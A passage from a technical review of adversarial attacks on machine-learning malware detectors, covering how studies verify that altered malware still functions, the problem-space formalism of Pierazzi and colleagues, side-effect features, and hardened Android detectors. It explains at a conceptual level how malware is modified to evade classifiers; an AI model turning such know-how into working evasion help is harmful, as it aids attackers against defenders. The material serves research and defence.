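But the definition doesn't cover behavior outside the test suite. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions can take $2^{20}$, or about a million, different paths, and a suite of 100 runs covers at most 0.01% of them. The definition also sets no minimum for the suite. If the only test were whether a program starts, any two programs that start would count as equivalent. Two programs that crash in the same way could also count as equivalent under a larger suite, since the definition compares them only with each other. A claim that an attack "preserves semantics"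 in this sense therefore means only that the two programs behaved the same on the tests in the suite.

### Arguing from how the change was made

Although program equivalence is undecidable in general, it can still be proved for some pairs of programs. If a change affects only content that the program never executes or reads, the altered program must behave like the original on every input, whereas a test suite can only check the inputs it includes.

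Pierazzi and colleagues compared how earlier attacks, and their own attack on Android apps, supported the claim that the altered files still worked. Of the seven attacks on programs or documents, four relied on an argument about how the files were changed, and three were tested by running the altered files.

Each argument covers only one kind of change. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, attackers have to devise their own methods of changing a feature without breaking the program, and these methods usually work only for that feature. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2021) add in *Adversarial EXEmples* that changing only the unused parts of a file may make an attack less effective.

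The argument can also fail because its premise is false. A program may inspect its own file for changes, or keep data in a place that looks unused. Park and Yener describe an attack whose designers said it should preserve function by construction, but who found that it broke files with unusual formats. The designers thought they could solve the problem by screening out originals that standard tools could not parse correctly, but that would protect the attack's success rate by leaving out some of the malware.

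Another possibility is that the argument is sound but the software that makes the change also does something else. In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023) tested four generators, programs that alter malware automatically, including one of their own. Each generator made one kind of change at a time to 100 harmless Windows programs, and the team counted how many still behaved as before in a sandbox.

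For one kind of change, every generator left at least 99 of the 100 programs intact. For another, the four generators left 4, 75, 85 and 98 intact. All four attempted the same kind of addition, which should not have affected behaviour, so the differences must come from how they carried it out. Kozák and colleagues found that a software library used by some of the generators can make unnecessary changes to the file. Their own generator matched or beat the others on every change, but at worst it left only 66 of the 100 programs intact. Because they also designed the test, an independent repetition would be useful.

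These counts are for single changes, but the team's generator could make up to 50 changes to one file. If each change left 98% of files intact and failures were independent, about 82% of files would be intact after ten changes ($0.98^{10}$) and about 36% after fifty. Failures are probably not independent, since an unusual file may break at the first change while an ordinary one survives them all, so the real losses could be much smaller. The team approved each kind of change in advance and did not check the finished files, so the study does not show how many still worked.

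### Watching the program run

The alternative is to run both versions in a sandbox and compare what they do. This can catch damage that nobody predicted, including damage done by a faulty tool. But the result depends on what the researchers compare, how often they run each program and whether it behaves normally in the sandbox.

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, compared the operating-system functions that each program called before and after it was altered. They counted a program as still working if it made the same calls in the same order and got the same results. Calls added by the attack were exempt from this comparison but had to succeed. All 18,000 altered files passed. They also checked one file's purpose directly, confirming that an altered piece of ransomware still encrypted files.

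Their rule is strict about the order of calls but doesn't cover the details passed to each one, such as which file to write to. A program that wrote the right number of times to the wrong files could pass.

*Tarallo* (2025) used a more careful procedure, running each original and each altered version five times, and found a lower figure, with functionality surviving in 89% of cases. Some of the other 11% may also have been intact, because a program can behave differently from one run to the next, for instance when it uses random numbers or waits for a network. *Tarallo* points out that earlier studies missed this variation because they did not run each program several times.

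The gap between 100% and 89% is therefore poor evidence that one attack does more damage than the other. The perfect score is also somewhat surprising, because chance variation should make some undamaged files fail an exact comparison. Either the 18,000 programs behaved very consistently or the comparison was looser than its definition suggests.

Kozák and colleagues ran each version three times to allow for chance variation. They compared three kinds of record: the system functions called, the processes started, and matches with a list of known behaviour patterns. A record counted as the same if it agreed at least 95% with one from the original. They chose this threshold so that unaltered programs would reliably match themselves.

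However, the rule for passing a file is lenient. The text requires only two of the three kinds of record to match, so a program could pass even if its function calls had changed completely. The pseudocode is even more lenient because it adds up matches across all three runs, so a file can pass if just one kind of record matches in two runs.

#### Malware that hides

Some malware checks for signs that it is running in a sandbox and suppresses its harmful behaviour if it finds any. If the original and the altered version both do nothing, their records match, and the altered version counts as working even though its harmful function was never observed.

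This is why Kozák and colleagues tested their changes on harmless programs, which are unlikely to hide their behavior. But they took those programs from a fresh installation of Windows and kept only the ones that ran in the sandbox. Such files are likely to be well formed, and the attack in Park and Yener's survey failed on malware with irregular formats. Real malware could therefore survive the changes less often than these programs did.

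#### Paths that never run

A test run shows only part of what a program can do, even if the program hides nothing. A function may wait for a certain date, a reply from a server or an action by the user. *Tarallo* acknowledges that sandbox settings cannot cover every scenario, so some software shows only limited behaviour there. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started their altered apps on a phone emulator, but called this a smoke test, a quick check for obvious damage. They could not automatically explore every path through an app.

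*Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023) combined observation with an argument from construction. It ran 50 pairs of original and altered apps and found the same behaviour and the same screens in each pair. It also added logging to the inserted code, and the logs showed that the inserted functions did not run. The logging tested the argument's premise, that the inserted code never runs, directly instead of inferring it from similar behaviour. But the logs cover only the paths the apps took in those runs, and 50 apps is a small sample.

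#### Originals that do not work

Comparing altered malware with its original also requires an original that works. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (Ebrahimi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) excluded more than 90% of its original dataset as nonfunctional. It then compared VirusTotal behaviour reports from before and after alteration, and found that the key parts stayed the same for all 6,037 samples studied.

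Their wording suggests, but does not state outright, that most of the excluded files were already failing before the attack. If so, a team that skipped this step could have altered tens of thousands of files that already didn't work, found that each behaved like its original, and reported near-perfect preservation. Old malware may fail for reasons unrelated to its code, such as depending on a server that no longer exists.

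Observation is also slow. Aryal and colleagues consider it unrealistic to run every altered file in a sandbox, and want researchers to develop faster automatic checks. Kozák and colleagues saved time by testing each kind of change once, before generating any malware, so they did not know how many of the files they produced still worked.

### What the literature reports

Many published attacks produce no program to run, so no one can test whether the altered malware still works. Park and Yener found in 2020 that many proposed attacks produced only a feature vector describing what an evasive file might look like. They do not say how many, but their survey of attacks that did produce working programs covers just eleven. Pierazzi and colleagues estimated that about 40 of more than 1,600 recent papers on adversarial machine learning concerned malware, and that many of those changed only feature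 vectors.

Park and Yener do not dismiss this work, but they ask that it include a discussion of how the attack could be extended to a real program. They distinguish a vector that fools a model from a file that poses an immediate threat.

Researchers whose attacks alter files often don't check that the altered malware still works. Kozák and colleagues listed eleven earlier attacks and found that seven had no empirical check of functionality, three were checked in a sandbox, and one was checked by manual examination. Aryal and colleagues make the stronger claim that most attacks still fail to preserve functionality, but they give no count, and a missing check does not prove that the files were broken.

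Dasgupta and Osman compared three attacks on 306 samples of Windows malware. Their formal problem statement requires the altered file to have the same functionality as the original, but their reported evasion rate counts every altered file that the classifier labels benign, whether or not it still works. They also report the time taken and the number of changes, but not how many files still worked. They therefore rank the attacks by evasion, speed and number of changes, and the ranking could change if broken files counted as failures.

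#### A dataset from 2026

A much larger recent collection has the same gap. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) released two sets of altered Windows malware, with 44,347 and 33,596 files. Of the originals that a widely used test classifier had detected, 98.35% in the larger set and 92.20% in the smaller set evaded it after alteration. The team removed files that were not valid Windows programs but did not check whether the rest still worked, which they considered beyond the scope of the project.

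Their reason is that the generators they used are designed to make only changes that preserve function. They concede that the output can still be faulty, and cite a study by Kozák and colleagues, which Jureček co-authored. That study tested the generator that later supplied 47.5% of the larger set. It left between 42 and 99 of 100 programs intact, depending on the change. These figures concern single changes to harmless programs, so they cannot be used to estimate how many files in the dataset are broken, but they do make it unsafe to assume that nearly all of the files work.

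Košťál and Jureček still found that the same generator had returned identical files for different inputs in 2,475 cases and the unaltered input in 502 more. A single output cannot behave like several different originals unless those originals already behaved alike. The team rejected these files and used alternatives. Such failures are easy to find by comparing files, but someone has to run an altered program to find out whether it still works.

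#### Counting the failures

Success rates also depend on which failures a study leaves out. In the Android experiment by Pierazzi and colleagues, the software that altered the apps finished without an error in 73.3% to 89.5% of attempts, depending on the detector and on how convincingly the altered app had to evade it. The paper's 100% success rate covers only those attempts, and counting the errors as failures would lower it to that range. The paper attributes the errors to bugs in a research prototype. That is a fair reason to ignore them when asking whether the attack is possible, but not when asking how often it works.

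Even a study that reports how many altered files evade the detector and how many still work may not report how many do both. If 60% evade and 80% still work, the share that does both could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Multiplying the two rates gives 48%, which is correct only if evading the detector and still working are unrelated. They may well be related, since a more extensive change could make a file more likely both to evade and to break.

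A low survival rate matters less to an attacker than to a researcher, because an attacker who can test the altered copies needs only one that works and can discard the rest. Broken files make published success rates unreliable, but the attacks may still be harmful.

### Ransomware that forgets to ask for money

Suppose an attacker alters a piece of ransomware. The new version evades the detector, starts normally and encrypts the victim's files, but it never displays the demand for payment.

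This file parses and starts, but it does not behave like the original. It fails if the attacker wanted money, because the victim does not know whom to pay, but it succeeds if the attacker wanted only to destroy data. The victim loses the files in either case, so labeling this program benign is a serious mistake.

The published checks would give different results for this file. Rosenberg and colleagues' rule would reject it if the original displayed its demand in the sandbox, since a single missing call is enough. Kozák and colleagues' rule might accept it. If the original makes 10,000 calls and 20 of them display the demand, 99.8% of the calls are still there, well above a 95% threshold. Under Pierazzi and colleagues' definition, the result depends on whether anybody included a test for the demand. If the sandbox stopped both programs before encryption had finished, none of these comparisons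 would reveal the difference.

Dasgupta and Osman write that the two files must have the same functionality, but their notation gives functionality only two values, benign and malicious. Under a literal reading of that notation, this file would meet the requirement, and so would a password stealer that an alteration had turned into ransomware.

If altered ransomware encrypts a victim's files but fails to display the ransom demand, it should count as a successful evasion in a study of how well a detector protects people, because it got through and did harm. It should count as a failure in a study of whether criminals would adopt the attack, because it earns them nothing. Both verdicts would switch for a version that displays the demand but encrypts nothing, since it does much less damage but some frightened victims might still pay.

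## From feature vectors back to real programs

Whichever standard of "working" a researcher adopts, an attacker needs an actual file, but methods borrowed from image research produce only a feature vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers call the search for a real object that matches a chosen vector the inverse feature-mapping problem. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a study of attacks on PDF malware detectors, already treated that name as well known.

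### The mapping and what it loses

The problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of real objects that a detector classifies, here programs. The feature space $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible feature vectors, including those that no program has. A feature mapping $\varphi$ takes each program $z$ to its vector $x = \varphi(z)$. For a detector built on the EMBER features, $\varphi$ is the extraction code. Some detectors have no separate extraction code because a neural network learns its own features from the raw bytes. Pierazzi and colleagues count this as an implicit feature mapping.

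Turning a feature vector back into an image is easy. If the model's input is the list of pixel values, an attacker who has computed a new list already has the new image. The only extra step is to round each value to one of the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store, which changes it by at most half a level, or about 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale. Every combination of levels is a valid image, even if it looks like static.

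A mapping is invertible if every vector leads back to exactly one object. For programs this fails in two ways. First, many programs share a vector because extraction throws away most of the file, which is why *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading and hardening malware detectors, calls the process lossy. This alone is not much of an obstacle, since an attacker needs only one program with the right vector, but the vector doesn't determine how to build that program or what it would do.

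The more serious failure is that some vectors correspond to no program. Suppose a detector records the share of a file that each of the 256 possible byte values makes up. The shares must add up to 1, so a vector in which one share rises and the other 255 stay the same matches no possible file. An attack that treats the 256 numbers as independent will almost always produce vectors like this.

A mapping is differentiable if a very small change to the object produces a proportionately small change in its features. The gradient then shows how to change the object itself, not just its feature vector. Neural networks that classify images have this property. Nobody can reconstruct a photograph exactly from a network's internal features, but an attacker can still compute how each pixel affects the score. This does not work for a program, because nobody can change an instruction by a thousandth. The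 gradient may show that lowering the value of some feature would reduce the score, but not which edit to the file would lower that value.

Pierazzi and colleagues compared eleven attacks from different fields. They classed the mapping from inputs to feature vectors as differentiable but not invertible for the four attacks on images, faces, audio and text, and as neither for the seven on programs and documents.

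### Unpredictable in both directions

It is also hard to predict how a change to a program will affect its features. Quiring, Maier and Rieck called these two difficulties the "problem-feature space dilemma" in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019). They studied software that predicts who wrote a piece of source code from its style, such as a preference for one kind of loop.

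In their example, moving one variable's declaration down a few lines leaves the program's behavior unchanged but alters many features, including word frequencies and parts of the tree that represents the code's structure. Many systems also rescale their features by how common each one is, so editing a single statement can shift several numbers at once. Working from the vector is no easier. Subtracting one program's vector from another's is simple arithmetic, but the result may describe a tree that the programming language's rules forbid.

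Quiring and colleagues avoided the need for an inverse mapping from features to code by changing the code itself and using the classifier's output on each new version to guide the search. Their method reduced the accuracy of two attribution systems from over 88% to 1% on code by 204 programmers. The attack targeted authorship attribution rather than malware detection, but it shows that an attacker can succeed without an inverse mapping. The lack of one prevents attackers from directly using methods designed for images, but it does not make a classifier secure.

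### Four constraints

In 2020, Pierazzi and colleagues described attacks on real objects in general terms. They write $\mathbf{T}$ for a sequence of changes and $\mathbf{T}(z)$ for the result of applying them to an object $z$. The designer of such an attack should state four kinds of constraint on the result.

| Constraint | What the researcher has to specify | Example for an image | Example for a program |
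|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations, $\mathcal{T}$ | Which changes the attacker can make | Set any pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255 | Add content but never remove any |
| Preserved semantics, $\Upsilon$ | What must stay the same, with tests for it | The picture does not turn into one of another class | The malicious function survives |
| Plausibility, $\Pi$ | What a person inspecting the object must find normal | Nobody can see the change | The source code looks as though a person wrote it |
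| Robustness to preprocessing, $\Lambda$ | Which automatic clean-up the change must survive | Compression of the image | Removal of code that never runs |

The image attack in their comparison uses a single cap on the perturbation's norm as a proxy for both preserved semantics and plausibility. The attacks on programs and documents instead rely on separate arguments and tests, such as the test suites described in the previous section.

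The preprocessing constraint covers whatever happens to a file before it reaches the learned model. If the defender's software strips out unused code first, an attack that relies on unused code will fail. Formally, the constraint requires $\mathbf{A}(\mathbf{T}(z)) = \mathbf{T}(z)$ for every clean-up operation $\mathbf{A}$ in $\Lambda$, meaning that the operation must leave the altered object unchanged. Taken literally, this is too strict, because compression alters nearly every picture and a program may have contained unused code before the attack. An attacker only needs the detector to give the wrong label after the clean-up. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, an extended version of the 2020 paper, lists "absent artifacts" in place of this constraint. In the 2020 paper, artifacts are traces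 of the alteration that a defender could spot without machine learning.

Pierazzi and colleagues write $\Gamma$ for the set of four constraints and $\mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma$ when an altered object satisfies them. These constraints on real objects imply a set of constraints on feature vectors, which they call $\Omega$. For example, if an attacker can add components but not remove any, a feature that records whether a component is present can change from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0.

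Some constraints on real programs can't be expressed as conditions on the feature vector. For example, an attacker may want the program to stay about as large as ordinary software, but the detector may not record size. So a vector must satisfy $\Omega$ to come from a valid altered program, but satisfying $\Omega$ doesn't guarantee that such a program exists.

### Side-effect features

Suppose an attacker wants to add one feature, which records that a program calls a certain function. The call needs valid parameters, and the program has to import the code that the function depends on. Each of these may register as a feature of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call such features side-effect features, because they change only to keep the altered object within the constraints. If $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that the attacker planned and $\eta$ is the vector of side effects, the real program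 has the features

$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta.$$

Adding the same component can have different side effects in different programs, because one program may already contain the supporting code that another lacks. These side effects also have no particular relation to the gradient, so they can raise or lower the malice score.

Network traffic has the same complication. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that an attacker who alters real packets has no guarantee of ending up near the intended features. Side effects vary a lot between attacks, however. Pierazzi and colleagues judged that five of their eleven attacks had no side effects, three had approximately zero, and three had enough to count. One of the five without side effects targeted Windows programs, so side effects are common in software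 but not inevitable.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $f(x)$ be the detector's malice score minus its threshold, so that a negative value means "benign". (The paper's definition handles any number of labels. It takes the highest score among the wrong labels, from the attacker's point of view, and subtracts the score of the label the attacker wants.) The attacker's problem is then

$$\min_{\mathbf{T} \in \mathcal{T}} \; f(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma.$$

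The attacker considers every available sequence of changes, keeps those that produce a valid program, and picks the one whose features the detector scores as least malicious. The attack succeeds if that score is below the threshold.

The solution to this formula is a sequence of changes to a real object, rather than a vector as in the standard formula for images. The formula also has no distance term, so an altered program can be as far from the original as the attacker likes, provided that it satisfies $\Gamma$.

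### A worked example

A toy detector, unrelated to the earlier one, has seven yes-or-no features. Feature A has a weight of 3, B and E have weights of 0.5, and C, D, F and G have weights of −1 each. The detector adds up the weights of the features a program has and labels the program "malicious" if the score is 1 or more. The attacker's program has only A and B, so it scores 3.5.

The smallest evasive perturbation deletes only A, which lowers the score to 0.5. But the malware can't run without what A records, so the resulting file would be harmless.

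Suppose a researcher notices this and writes a rule that features can only be added. Adding C, D and F gives 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the vector evades with three changes. But now suppose that a program can't have C without also having E, perhaps because C records a component that needs another one in order to load. A real program with C, D and F also has E, and it scores 3.5 − 3 + 0.5 = 1.0, which the detector labels malicious. With the features in alphabetical order, the three parts of the equation for side effects are:

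- the original vector, $x = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$
- the planned perturbation, $\delta^* = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0)$
- the side effects, $\eta = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$

An attacker who sticks to this plan also has to add G, which brings the score to 0.0 and the total to five changes instead of the planned three.

Five changes is not the minimum, though. Adding D, F and G without C also gives 0.5 and takes only three changes, because none of them requires E. The two sets of three look equally good in feature space and differ only in what a working program requires, which the weights don't capture. If all four helpful features needed E, every evasion by addition would take at least five changes.

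Side effects could also have helped the attacker. If C had brought in G instead of E, adding C and D would have been enough, since the score would have been 3.5 − 3 = 0.5.

How much side effects matter also depends on how far past the threshold the attacker aims. An attacker who wants the lowest possible score adds all four helpful features, for a predicted score of −0.5. Including E raises the real score to 0.0, which is worse than planned but still benign. Pierazzi and colleagues note more generally that if an attack has already reached the lowest score that $\Omega$ allows, a real program can at best equal it. For an attack that only just crosses the threshold, nobody can say in advance whether side effects will help or hurt.

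### When a real attack cannot exist

By Theorem 1 of the paper, an altered program that satisfies $\Gamma$ can evade the detector only if some perturbation $\delta$ satisfies $\Omega$ and gives $f(x + \delta) < 0$, so a real attack requires that a feature-space attack exist.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove this by contradiction, but a direct argument is shorter. Suppose that a valid, evasive program exists, and let $\delta$ be its feature vector minus that of the original. The program satisfies $\Gamma$, and $\Gamma$ implies every constraint in $\Omega$, so $\delta$ satisfies $\Omega$. The detector labels the program benign, so $f(x + \delta) < 0$. Therefore $\delta$ is a feature-space attack.

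This is useful to a defender because it can show that evasion is impossible before anyone builds a program. If the weight of A in the toy detector is raised from 3 to 6, the malware scores 6.5, and adding all four helpful features lowers the score only to 2.5. No program that keeps A and B can evade this detector, whatever else its author adds, and the defender can establish this without knowing which components depend on which.

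The argument still works if the researcher leaves some real constraints out of $\Omega$, since that only makes the set of permitted perturbations larger. If no attack exists in the larger set, none exists in the smaller one. But leaving out too many constraints makes the theorem useless. With no constraints, an attacker could replace the malware's vector with a harmless program's, so a feature-space attack would always exist and the theorem would never rule anything out.

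The theorem also requires that no feature-space attack exists. For a linear detector and an attacker who can only add features, a researcher can check this by adding up the negative weights. For a neural network, the check may require a formal proof, and failing to find an attack is much weaker evidence.

### When a real attack must exist

An attack that succeeds in feature space may not be possible with a real program. If C and D were the only helpful features the attacker could add in the original toy detector, a researcher unaware of this limit would find that C, D and F evade on paper. But the best real programs would have either D alone, which scores 2.5, or C, D and E, which score 2.0. *Phantomware* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic malware to train detectors, makes the general point that the set of variants that both work and evade can be empty, in which case no search method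 will find one. This does not establish how often the set is empty.

Theorem 2 supplies a sufficient condition, which has two parts:

- some perturbation $\delta^*$ that satisfies $\Omega$ evades the detector
- for every perturbation $\delta$ that satisfies $\Omega$, a sequence of changes exists that produces a valid object with exactly the features $x + \delta$

If both parts hold, a real attack exists. The second part covers the perturbation $\delta^*$, so some sequence of changes produces a valid object with the features $x + \delta^*$, and the detector misclassifies that object.

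The second part is stronger than necessary to prove existence. One valid object with the features $x + \delta^*$ would be enough, even if every other perturbation were impossible to realise. Pierazzi and colleagues require every perturbation to be realisable because the attacker may not know about that particular object, so the theorem is partly about what an attacker can rely on. Their proof makes the even stronger assumption that the attacker can set any single feature to any value while all the others stay fixed, and can therefore apply $\delta^*$ one feature at a time without side effects.

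*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) observes that influential work on adversarial examples demonstrated its results on images, and so assumed that attackers can alter features arbitrarily and independently. This is roughly true for images, because an attacker can change one pixel and leave the rest alone. A modified feature vector therefore already corresponds to a real image. In many other fields, features are subject to constraints that don't apply to pixels.

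Programs usually meet the necessary condition, because a feature-space attack exists, but not the sufficient one, because their features depend on each other. The two theorems therefore neither rule out a real attack nor guarantee one. Pierazzi and colleagues add a corollary for a common intermediate case, in which the attacker can control some of the features exactly. The attacker can then search only those features and treat them as an image researcher would treat pixels. In the toy detector these features are D, F and G, which is why the attack that uses only them works exactly as planned.

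### What a norm cap does to the theorem

The proof of Theorem 1 requires every constraint in $\Omega$ to follow from the real constraints. A norm cap on malware does not, because the requirement that a program run and do its job doesn't imply a limit of two changed features, or even of a hundred.

If an attacker can make at most two additions against the original toy detector, the lowest score they can reach is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, so no feature-space attack exists. But a working program with D, F and G added scores 0.5, so a real attack does exist. The researcher's cap excludes it because it changes three features, although nothing in $\Gamma$ rules it out. Under an arbitrary cap, the absence of a feature-space attack proves only that no real attack exists within the cap.

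Image researchers can argue that the cap belongs to $\Gamma$ because they use it to define which changes preserve a picture's content. The theorem then holds for attackers who respect that definition. Malware researchers cannot make this argument, because a norm does not define which changes preserve a program's behavior.

Experiments often mix constraints derived from the file format with constraints the researchers chose. In their 2013 attack on PDF detectors, Biggio and colleagues used features that count how often certain keywords occur in a document. They let the counts rise but not fall, and justified this by the structure of PDF files. They also capped every count at 100, because that was close to the 95th percentile for each feature in their data. A PDF with a count of 150 is unusual but may well open normally, so finding no attack within the cap would not have ruled out one beyond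 it. Even the additions-only rule is a little too strict if an attacker can safely remove some of the content.

*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a robustness contest for Android malware detectors that continues the practice of limiting how many features an attacker may change. One track attacks feature vectors directly and measures how much malware a detector still catches when the attacker may change 25, 50 or 100 of up to 1,461,078 yes-or-no features. Another track uses problem-space attacks but also allows at most 100 changed features. A fixed limit makes entries easy to rank, but a detector that withstands every attack in either track might miss a working malicious app with 101 changed features.

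Pierazzi and colleagues built an Android attack that evaded a detector hardened against feature-space changes. They conclude that norm limits are often insufficient for judging real risk when the feature space is not closely related to the space of real programs. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a way to train Android detectors, adds that side-effect features create a gap between the robustness a detector learns from altered vectors and its robustness against real programs.

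### How many vectors survive the trip

Ling and colleagues consider it far harder to find an adversarial malware file than to find adversarial features. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for the difference in PDF malware. Chen, Wang and colleagues attacked 13 neural networks, most of them trained to resist attacks. They ran a gradient attack on the feature vectors of 3,416 malicious documents, with no limit on the size of the change. They then turned 495 of the vectors back into PDFs, choosing documents whose network activity a sandbox could recognise.

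| What the attack has to produce | Share that the 13 networks still caught, on average |
|---|---|
| An evasive feature vector | 0.62% |
| A real PDF that evades | 35.23% |
| A real PDF that evades and is still malicious | 94.25% |

The attack succeeded about 99% of the time on vectors, about 65% on files, and about 6% when the files also had to remain harmful. The comparison is not exact, because the vector figure covers the full set of documents and the other two cover the 495. The drop from 99% to 65% is what one would expect if real files end up with different features from the ones the attack planned. The further drop to 6% comes from excluding files that evaded detection but had lost their malicious function.

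Chen and colleagues also tested four monotonic classifiers, whose maliciousness score never falls when a feature value rises. Every attack on them succeeded on feature vectors, but none produced a working malicious PDF, because the attack always evaded detection by deleting the exploit, the part of the document that does the damage. This is the same mistake as deleting A from the toy detector's sample.

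The 94.25% figure is not a reliable measure of the networks' robustness. The gradient attack was not designed to keep the documents malicious, so its failures reflect the attack as much as the detectors. The undefended network in the group caught 98.78% by the strictest measure, but a different attack by Chen and colleagues evaded it for every starting document with at most two changes. That attack altered actual PDFs and used a sandbox to check that they stayed malicious. The failure of most converted vectors is therefore weak evidence about whether evasive files exist.

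### Where the account depends on judgement

The formal account requires researchers to state their assumptions, but some are hard to define precisely, and plausibility is the most subjective. Pierazzi and colleagues define it as passing a set of typically manual tests, and acknowledge that it may be hard to automate. Quiring and colleagues, for instance, showed altered source code to 15 people, who found it hard to tell from unmodified code. Other participants, or the same ones with more time, might have judged differently.

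It isn't clear that malware studies should require plausibility. Quiring and colleagues describe it as the counterpart of imperceptibility in images. They needed it because an attacker who wants to frame another programmer must expect somebody to read the code. A victim who opens an infected file doesn't read its code. If a study imposes plausibility on attackers who don't need it, $\Gamma$ becomes too narrow and Theorem 1 weakens, as it does under a norm cap. The absence of a feature-space attack then shows only that no plausible attack exists, and an implausible one might still work. The constraint makes more sense for malware that has to get past a human analyst.

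The list of available transformations raises a similar difficulty. In theory, $\mathbf{T}$ may turn a program into any other program, including one the attacker has written from scratch, but in practice researchers list the automated changes that their own software can make. Even if no attack exists within that list, attackers with other tools or more patience may still succeed.

Pierazzi and colleagues point out that nobody can write $\Gamma$ in closed form, as a set of formulas that a computer could solve directly. Whether a program still works after a change depends on the whole program, so it is generally infeasible to compute the exact side effects without building the altered version. $\Gamma$ determines $\Omega$ by definition, but a researcher who cannot write down $\Gamma$ has to work out its consequences by hand and may include a rule that some valid programs break.

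Researchers have had partial success in writing such rules down. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) handles limits on single features, dependencies between features, and ratios. In the toy detector, the rule that C needs E becomes $x_C - x_E \le 0$, and an attack that obeys it will never produce C, D and F without E. The method still looks for the smallest valid perturbation in the L2 norm, so distance remains its measure of a good attack. *CaFA* (2025), a method for tabular data, distinguishes rules about the values a feature can take from rules about how features and records relate. A vector that breaks either kind of rule matches no real object.

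These formulas can show that a vector is impossible, but a vector that satisfies all of them may still not correspond to any working program. The alternative is to change real programs from the start, which *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) says produces feasible examples by construction. This requires specifying suitable changes for each kind of object, and the tests by Kozák and colleagues showed that supposedly harmless changes sometimes break the file.

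Everything in the account also depends on the feature mapping $\varphi$. With a different mapping, the same edit to the same program has different side effects, and a detector that was open to attack may no longer be. Defenders choose the mapping, so they have some control over this. Gimenez and colleagues argue that defenders should tackle adversarial examples in the mapping itself, because the malware experts who write it can exploit the structure of programs and general-purpose classifiers cannot.

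## Whether robustness to small perturbations protects against working malware

Defenders who keep their existing features can try to make the model robust to small changes in them. If that robustness also protected against working malware, it would matter little that the small-perturbation premise fits attackers poorly. Only experiments can show whether it does, because training on unrealistic examples may or may not make a model robust to realistic attacks.

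### Robustness as a count of changed features

Early work on Android malware often measured an attack by the number of features it changed. In *Adversarial examples for malware detection*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2017) capped that number at 20. The cap was not needed to keep the apps working, because the attack only added features and a twenty-first harmless addition would not have broken an app. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* lists the cap among the attack's limitations.

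Sec-SVM, a defence that Demontis, Melis and colleagues proposed in 2017, relies on the same kind of count. It is a hardened version of DREBIN, an Android malware detector that records which of a long list of components, such as permissions and web addresses, an app has. DREBIN uses a support vector machine (SVM), a type of linear classifier, and training can give a few of these features large weights. Sec-SVM limits the size of every weight, so an attacker has to change more features to evade detection.

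Suppose a detector labels an app malicious when its score is 0 or more, and a piece of malware scores 4. If two harmless-looking features have weights of −2.5 each, adding both brings the score to −1. If every weight must be between −0.5 and 0.5, malware with the same score needs at least nine additions to get below 0.

The original evaluation of Sec-SVM measured the attacker's effort by the number of features changed, so changing nine features counted as more work than changing two. That count is a fair measure only if every feature takes about the same effort to change. In a real app, one piece of added code can bring in many features, including side effects, so changing nine features might take nine edits or only one.

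### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues tested both detectors against altered apps. They collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious, and trained the detectors on two thirds. They split the apps at random rather than by date, so that changes in malware over time could not explain a successful evasion. For each detector, they then altered the malicious apps it had caught in the remaining third.

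The attacker in this experiment knew everything about the detector and could add code from harmless apps but not remove anything. No norm limited the number of changed features. The added code never ran, so the malware should have behaved as before. In one setting, an altered app only had to cross the detector's threshold. In a more demanding one, it had to score about as low as many harmless apps.

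Every app the software managed to produce evaded its detector in both settings. Sec-SVM did force the attacker to change more features, over 50 on average according to the paper. A test that capped changes at 20 features would have ruled out an attack of that size and made Sec-SVM look secure.

The extra features made little visible difference to the apps. Pierazzi and colleagues compared the altered apps with harmless ones on several general statistics, and the vast majority fell within the normal range. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM looked much like those that evaded DREBIN. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to alter. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring effort by the size of the perturbation overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness.

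The 100% success rate leaves out apps on which the software failed, and the team only smoke-tested the altered apps to check that they still ran. If the software's failures count as failed attacks, the attack failed about 9 to 12 percentage points more often against Sec-SVM than against DREBIN. The software finished without an error for 89.5% of apps against DREBIN and 80.4% against Sec-SVM in the easier setting, and for 85% and 73.3% in the harder one. Sec-SVM's benefit is real but much smaller than one would expect from the feature counts, and better software might close the gap.

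Sec-SVM also missed more unaltered malware, so an attacker who changed nothing would have had a better chance against the hardened detector. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN caught 5,330 and Sec-SVM caught 4,108, so the share missed rose from about 10% to 31%. The defence may not account for the whole increase, because the team reports that its version of Sec-SVM did not train perfectly, and the two detectors may also have raised different numbers of false alarms.

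### Training on vectors that match no program

The more common defence is adversarial training. In its standard form, the defender looks for model parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss low even when the attacker picks the worst available version of each input:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)$$

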